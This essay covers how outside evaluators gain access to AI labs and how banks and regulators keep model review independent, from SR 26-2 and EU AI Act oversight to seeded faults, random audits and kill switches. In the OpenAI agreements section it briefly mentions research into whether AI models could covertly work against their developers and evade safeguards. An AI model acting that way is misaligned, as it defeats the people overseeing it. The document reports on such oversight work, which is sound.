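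On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started working in its offices. They have desks, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR can publish its findings without the company's approval. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models, and METR can object publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

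UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of access, with METR so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can still publish freely. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but admitted that the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of practice, and argues that six people will struggle even to keep up with the documents. The August figures work out to about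 5,000 working agents for each evaluator.

Six people can still catch a lot without reading everything if they choose well what to examine. They can notice, for example, that a risk conclusion rests on a survey of 16 colleagues, or that nobody has checked the transcripts a grader passed. Their lack of authority is a bigger problem, because a bank examiner can make legally binding demands, whereas METR's main power is to publish. Its findings will change a release only if executives, customers or governments act on them.

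### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months |
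| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest current training run of one type | Narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's task comes closest to validation in the banking sense, because Transluce will check the tests that OpenAI uses to assess its models. A fault in OpenAI's test software or graders could affect the results for every model the company assesses, so even a short review may be very useful. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second, broader assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks.

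The agreements still give the evaluators less than the employee-like access Altman promised. They cannot use OpenAI's Slack, and the company limits whom they can talk to. As thezvi notes, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the kind of check that internal auditors do in a bank. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and argues that it must balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It also chose evaluators whom its critics respect.

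OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Outside evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if staff believe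 the dismissed employees' account, evaluators will hear less from the people who know where an assessment is weak.

The other companies that signed the accord have made a much vaguer commitment, which does not settle who will pay the evaluators, how much they will see or whom they will report to. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said AI companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers. Every company that signed, including Meta, still chooses how much access to give an evaluator.

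## Rules and review designs that keep scrutiny independent

AI developers can decide how much their outside evaluators see, but banks don't have that control over their examiners. In April 2026, however, US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, a shorter text that is much less specific about the checks they expect.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The new guidance keeps effective challenge, with much the same conditions as before. It differs more in its audience and its level of detail.

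| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Needs incentives, competence and influence | Needs expertise, independence and standing |
| Main audience | Banks with $1 billion or more in assets | Banks with more than $30 billion |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its importance |
| Overrides | Banks should track them and examine the reasons | No specific advice |
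| Spreadsheets | Particularly prone to model risk | Simple arithmetic in them is not a model |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |

The $1 billion figure comes from Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that examiners may not criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, their guidance on model risk. In a footnote, the agencies keep their power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. If a bank's validators report to the head of lending, an examiner who objects must argue that the arrangement is unsafe, which is easier after a large loss than before one. Validators may also find it harder to persuade a reluctant manager, because they can't warn that examiners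 will mark the bank down for ignoring the guidance.

OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, cites supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling as reasons for it, and says that practices should fit a bank's size and risks. Orrick adds that banks, especially small ones, had been applying SR 11-7 more rigidly than regulators intended. This is a real problem, because a small bank that revalidates 40 minor models every year has less time to check the one that sets its loan prices.

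The narrower definition of a model is harder to defend. It excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, however many people they affect. A bank that used an averaging rule like Robodebt's could reasonably conclude that SR 26-2 did not cover the rule. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count because it was a statistical model, even though staff ran it in spreadsheets.

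The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and expect banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. A credit score therefore falls within SR 26-2, but a language model that drafts the score's validation report does not. One critic, in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that banks have to sort out many AI problems themselves, especially those involving agents. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is less worried because he thinks examiners already have usable tools. In October, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism. She warned that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according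 to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

The agencies also promised a request for information (a formal call for public comments) on model risk and banks' use of AI. In May, Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) still described it as planned, and there is no clear sign that it has appeared since. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, has separately asked for comments on its IT examinations, partly because of threats from AI, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

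### The OCC's framework for AI

The OCC has partly filled the gap alone. On 4 November it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of generative and agentic AI. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI.)

The OCC (2026) suggests that controls could grow with the harm a system might do, however technically sophisticated it is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. This is hard to reconcile with SR 26-2, which excludes simple rules because they are simple.

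Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says that, for high-stakes uses, examiners may consider whether the people overseeing a system have enough information, authority and practical ability to step in. These resemble the conditions for effective challenge. The OCC recognises that validating a system once may not be enough, because a supplier's update or a changed prompt can alter what it does. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers. The lowest is for AI under human control that exposes no customer or financial data, and the highest is for largely autonomous AI that could affect customers or money.

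The framework creates no new duties for banks. The OCC disclosed that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. Many banks will offer the same assurance about their own AI-written reports, but it doesn't show how thoroughly the person checked them.

### What other rules require of a human reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more demanding on paper. It requires developers of "high-risk" systems, including most that score individuals' creditworthiness, to build them so that a person can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

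These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, because the trained doctors in Pakistan still did worse when ChatGPT's advice was flawed.

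For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm 1% of false matches. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both look at the same blurred photograph, both will confirm 5.5%.

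The EU Court of Justice dealt with nominal review more directly in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a score. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would escape the rules on automated decisions, and the lender would lack the information to explain the score.

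The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the score implies. But courts still have to decide when a lender relies too much on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. That is strong evidence of reliance, though a careful lender using a very accurate score would also seldom depart from it. The usual safeguards, a right to human intervention and a right to contest the decision, also apply only to one person's case and don't change the scoring formula.

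In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats unreviewed AI output as a violation of its manufacturing rules. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications, procedures and production records. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring an authorised person in the firm's quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The article also discusses how much review is enough. A reviewer who signs a 40-page procedure after two minutes has probably not checked it. If the FDA accepted lighter review for tools that firms had shown to be reliable, firms would have a reason to test them. Without such a standard, staff who could be responsible for a violation have little reason to review less, even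 when the tool is very accurate.

Illinois requires audits of large AI developers. These audits check the company rather than each output, and their value will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only confirmed that Anthropic had surveyed its staff about Opus 4.6 would have found nothing wrong, whereas METR asked whether the survey supported the conclusion.

### The case against mandatory human oversight

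In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't provide the oversight required, since they defer to wrong advice and override good advice. Green argues that the policies still legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. When a system fails, he adds, that person takes the blame in place of the officials who bought it and the company that sold it.

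Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt one. If they rely on human oversight, they should have evidence that it works in that setting, and the public should be able to review and approve the plan. A welfare department, for example, would have to show that its officers catch wrong debts before citing them as a safeguard.

Financial regulators have similar doubts, for a different reason, about keeping a "human in the loop", meaning a person who checks or approves what a system does as it works. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, thought retaining overall accountability was more important. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*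 quoted Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden as saying that summer that relying on a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic".

If a bank's agents take 100,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check one, a reviewer working seven hours can check 840. The bank would need about 120 reviewers to check every action, and most would go days without seeing a problem.

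According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants from banks and insurers thought that traditional validation would not be sustainable as generative and agentic AI spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. Their firms would save money if regulators agreed, but they may still be right about the volume of validation work.

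Making a senior manager accountable for the whole process gives them a reason to care about errors but no way to find them. The head of lending could be personally responsible for the small-business score and still sincerely believe a mistaken forecast that 2% of borrowers will default.

### The case for keeping people involved

Those who defend human oversight mostly concede that a person's presence isn't enough. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* accepts this, but notes that human judgement plays some part in most of the extra safeguards that financial firms reported in a 2025 survey, including alerts, performance monitoring and kill switches. If so, a firm that stops checking individual outputs will still need people who understand those outputs. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June show that members of the advisory group likewise treated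 human oversight as one safeguard among several, alongside adversarial testing and records that an auditor can follow.

People who handle cases also learn things that no one thought to test for. The Allegheny screeners knew what callers had alleged, and Robodebt got worse after officers stopped phoning recipients. Requiring human involvement can protect this source of information from budget cuts, even if the people involved miss many errors.

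Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that in October the three US supervisory agencies were asking banks whether humans remained involved in key decisions and how the banks could shut down autonomous systems.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an institution must show that its reviewers can find errors. Green would accept human oversight that had passed a test of this ability, and defenders of human oversight would benefit from having the results. Several ways of organising reviews would improve reviewers' effectiveness or measure it.

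### Judging before seeing the score

A loan officer can record her own estimate of a borrower's default risk before the bank shows her the model's. For a bakery with an expiring lease, the bank might then have her initial 10%, the model's 3% and her final 5%. Once it knows which borrowers defaulted, it can work out whether officers improve on the model and whether they would be more accurate if they revised their estimates less. It can also calculate how strongly the errors in their initial estimates correlate with the model's, which it can't do if officers always see the score first.

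*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people disliked the most effective ones. The study used online participants and questions about meals, so the effect on experienced loan officers could differ.

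The main drawback is the extra time. If reading a file from scratch takes 30 minutes and checking it with the score in view takes 10, the rule adds about 3,300 hours of work for 10,000 loans. Applying it to a random tenth of the loans would add about 330 hours and produce 1,000 independent judgements. Busy officers may type in a quick guess just to reveal the score, so the bank should check whether their first estimates predict anything.

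### Random full reviews of cases the model passed

To learn about the cases a model passes, an institution has to pick some at random and have someone examine them fully, from the original documents and without seeing the score. The team that wants the cases approved should not choose the sample.

Suppose a model passes 10,000 cases a year and 1% of them are truly dangerous, which makes 100. A random sample of 300 should contain:

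300 × 0.01 = 3 dangerous cases

There is about a 5% chance that the sample contains no dangerous cases. Reviewers also miss some of the dangerous cases they examine. If they recognise 60% of them, they will find 1.8 on average and have a 16% chance of finding none.

Suppose they find three dangerous cases and trust their judgement completely. The 95% confidence interval for the share of passed cases that are dangerous runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 20 to 290 cases a year. That rules out a share as high as one in ten, but it can't show whether the problem is getting worse. If the share doubled to 2% the next year, a sample of the same size would still contain three or fewer dangerous cases about 15% of the time.

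The review also leaves about 97 dangerous cases undetected. The three it finds can help the bank find others only if they have something in common. If all three borrowers had renegotiated earlier loans, for example, the bank could search the other 9,700 files for the same history.

At two hours each and $100 an hour, the reviews cost $60,000, or $20,000 for each dangerous case found. An institution can find more dangerous cases by concentrating on those that barely passed. If the 2,000 cases nearest the threshold contain 60 of the 100 dangerous ones, a sample of 300 from that group should contain nine. But the institution would learn nothing about the other 8,000, where the model was most confident and a serious mistake would be most surprising. Splitting the sample between the two groups is a reasonable compromise.

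### Seeded faults

Dangerous cases are hard to find partly because they are rare, and a reviewer who seldom finds anything gets used to answering "no". Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in images that resembled luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

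An institution can counter this by planting cases with known faults among the real ones. Suppose it adds 30 such cases to the 300 in the random sample. About one case in ten now contains something to find, and the institution can measure how often reviewers find it. If they catch 18 of the 30, their detection rate is 60%. If they also find two real dangerous cases, a rough estimate of the number in the sample is:

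2 ÷ 0.6 = 3.3

This works only if the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones. Reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, and nobody can plant a type of fault that nobody has thought of. If no one at the bank had wondered how the developers defined "repaid", the planted faults would not test whether reviewers check that definition. The bank could partly address this by planting faults that other banks discovered late.

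Someone has to create believable faults and remove them before they do harm. A forgotten error in a practice loan file might cost a little money, but one in a reactor's safety document could endanger people. The person who plants the faults therefore needs a complete list of them, which the reviewers must not see.

Seeded faults can also test whether anyone acts on a finding. The bank could send a deliberately flawed score through validation and see whether the approval committee stops it. Ahmadi Achachlouei similarly plants faults to measure what an AI reviewer adds, but that test ends with the reviewer's report and doesn't cover a committee's decision.

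### Reviewers with different data

A reviewer who works from other records can find faults that the model's own data doesn't show. For the small-business score, the bank could buy payment histories from a credit bureau and check whether borrowers it counts as having repaid are missing payments elsewhere. The Federal Reserve and OCC recommended such comparisons in 2011, but warned that a close match could give a bank false comfort.

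In the earlier table of joint errors, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.2 let the reviewer catch 196 more of the model's misses. If each extra catch saves $5,000, the change saves $980,000 and would justify spending up to that amount on data.

Truly separate data are hard to find. Credit bureaus get their information from lenders, so the bank may have reported its own renegotiated loans to the bureau as repaid. A validator who bought the bureau's data would then be checking the bank's records against a copy of the same mistake. Visiting a sample of the businesses or asking for their tax returns would be slower but more independent. When two sources differ, someone has to find out which is wrong, because the new data can have faults too.

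There is little direct evidence on how much this improves validation in banks. Extra information may have helped the Allegheny screeners resist wrong scores, but they were reviewing cases, not testing the model.

### A fallback that works without the model

A validator who recommends switching off a model will soon be asked how the bank will process tomorrow's loans. If nobody has an answer, the model stays on. A working fallback might be an older model, a simple scoring rule or a group of officers who still decide some loans unaided.

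SR 11-7 advised banks to have contingency plans in case a supplier's model became unavailable, and to keep as much knowledge of it as possible in-house. It also recommended testing the old and adjusted versions of a model side by side against actual results. JPMorgan could return to its old VaR model in May 2012 because staff could still run it. If the bank had also shown its managers both models' figures from January onward, they would have seen a gap of about $66 million and might have asked why.

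A written plan for working without the model can fail if staff have not practiced it. Suppose the bank has officers decide 5% of its 10,000 loans a year without the score, and they are wrong 15% of the time, compared with 10% for the model. The officers would make 25 more errors a year on those 500 loans than the model would. But they would keep their skills, and the bank would get an up-to-date comparison between people and the model. It is less certain that officers need this practice, since the Polish study of colonoscopy found signs of lost skill and the Norwegian one did not.

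Fallbacks for AI agents that trade or make payments also have to work quickly. Breeden said the Bank of England and its partners were considering whether markets need something like a kill switch, which would limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Halting trading is a crude fallback because it also stops people who urgently need to sell.

### Authority to stop a model

The other designs help reviewers find errors, but a manager can still ignore what they find. SR 11-7 stated that control staff should have the authority to restrict a model, and that a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies until they are fixed, except under very tight constraints. SR 26-2 doesn't spell out these powers.

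The authority is expensive when the reviewer is wrong. Suppose that stopping a lending model for two weeks costs $400,000 in lost business and extra work, and that an undetected fault would cost $5 million. The stop is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above:

$400,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 8%

A validator who follows this rule could be wrong nine times out of ten and still save the bank money. But after a few false alarms, the head of lending will probably ask the chief executive to take away the validator's power. A bank could protect that power by letting validators impose a short pause on their own, then having a committee from outside the lending business decide whether to continue the pause and record why.

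Approvals that expire take fewer resources and avoid some of the confrontation. If JPMorgan's validators had approved the new VaR model for only 30 days, the CIO would have had to automate the spreadsheets in that time or go back to the old model, without the validators having to confront the traders. SR 11-7 similarly suggested deadlines for completing validation when a bank uses a model before validation is complete.

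The Federal Reserve and OCC also suggested judging whether validators have influence by looking for actual cases in which their work changed a model or its use. A board could ask for a list of these cases every year. If the list was empty, the board could submit a model with a known fault to find out whether anyone listens to the validators.
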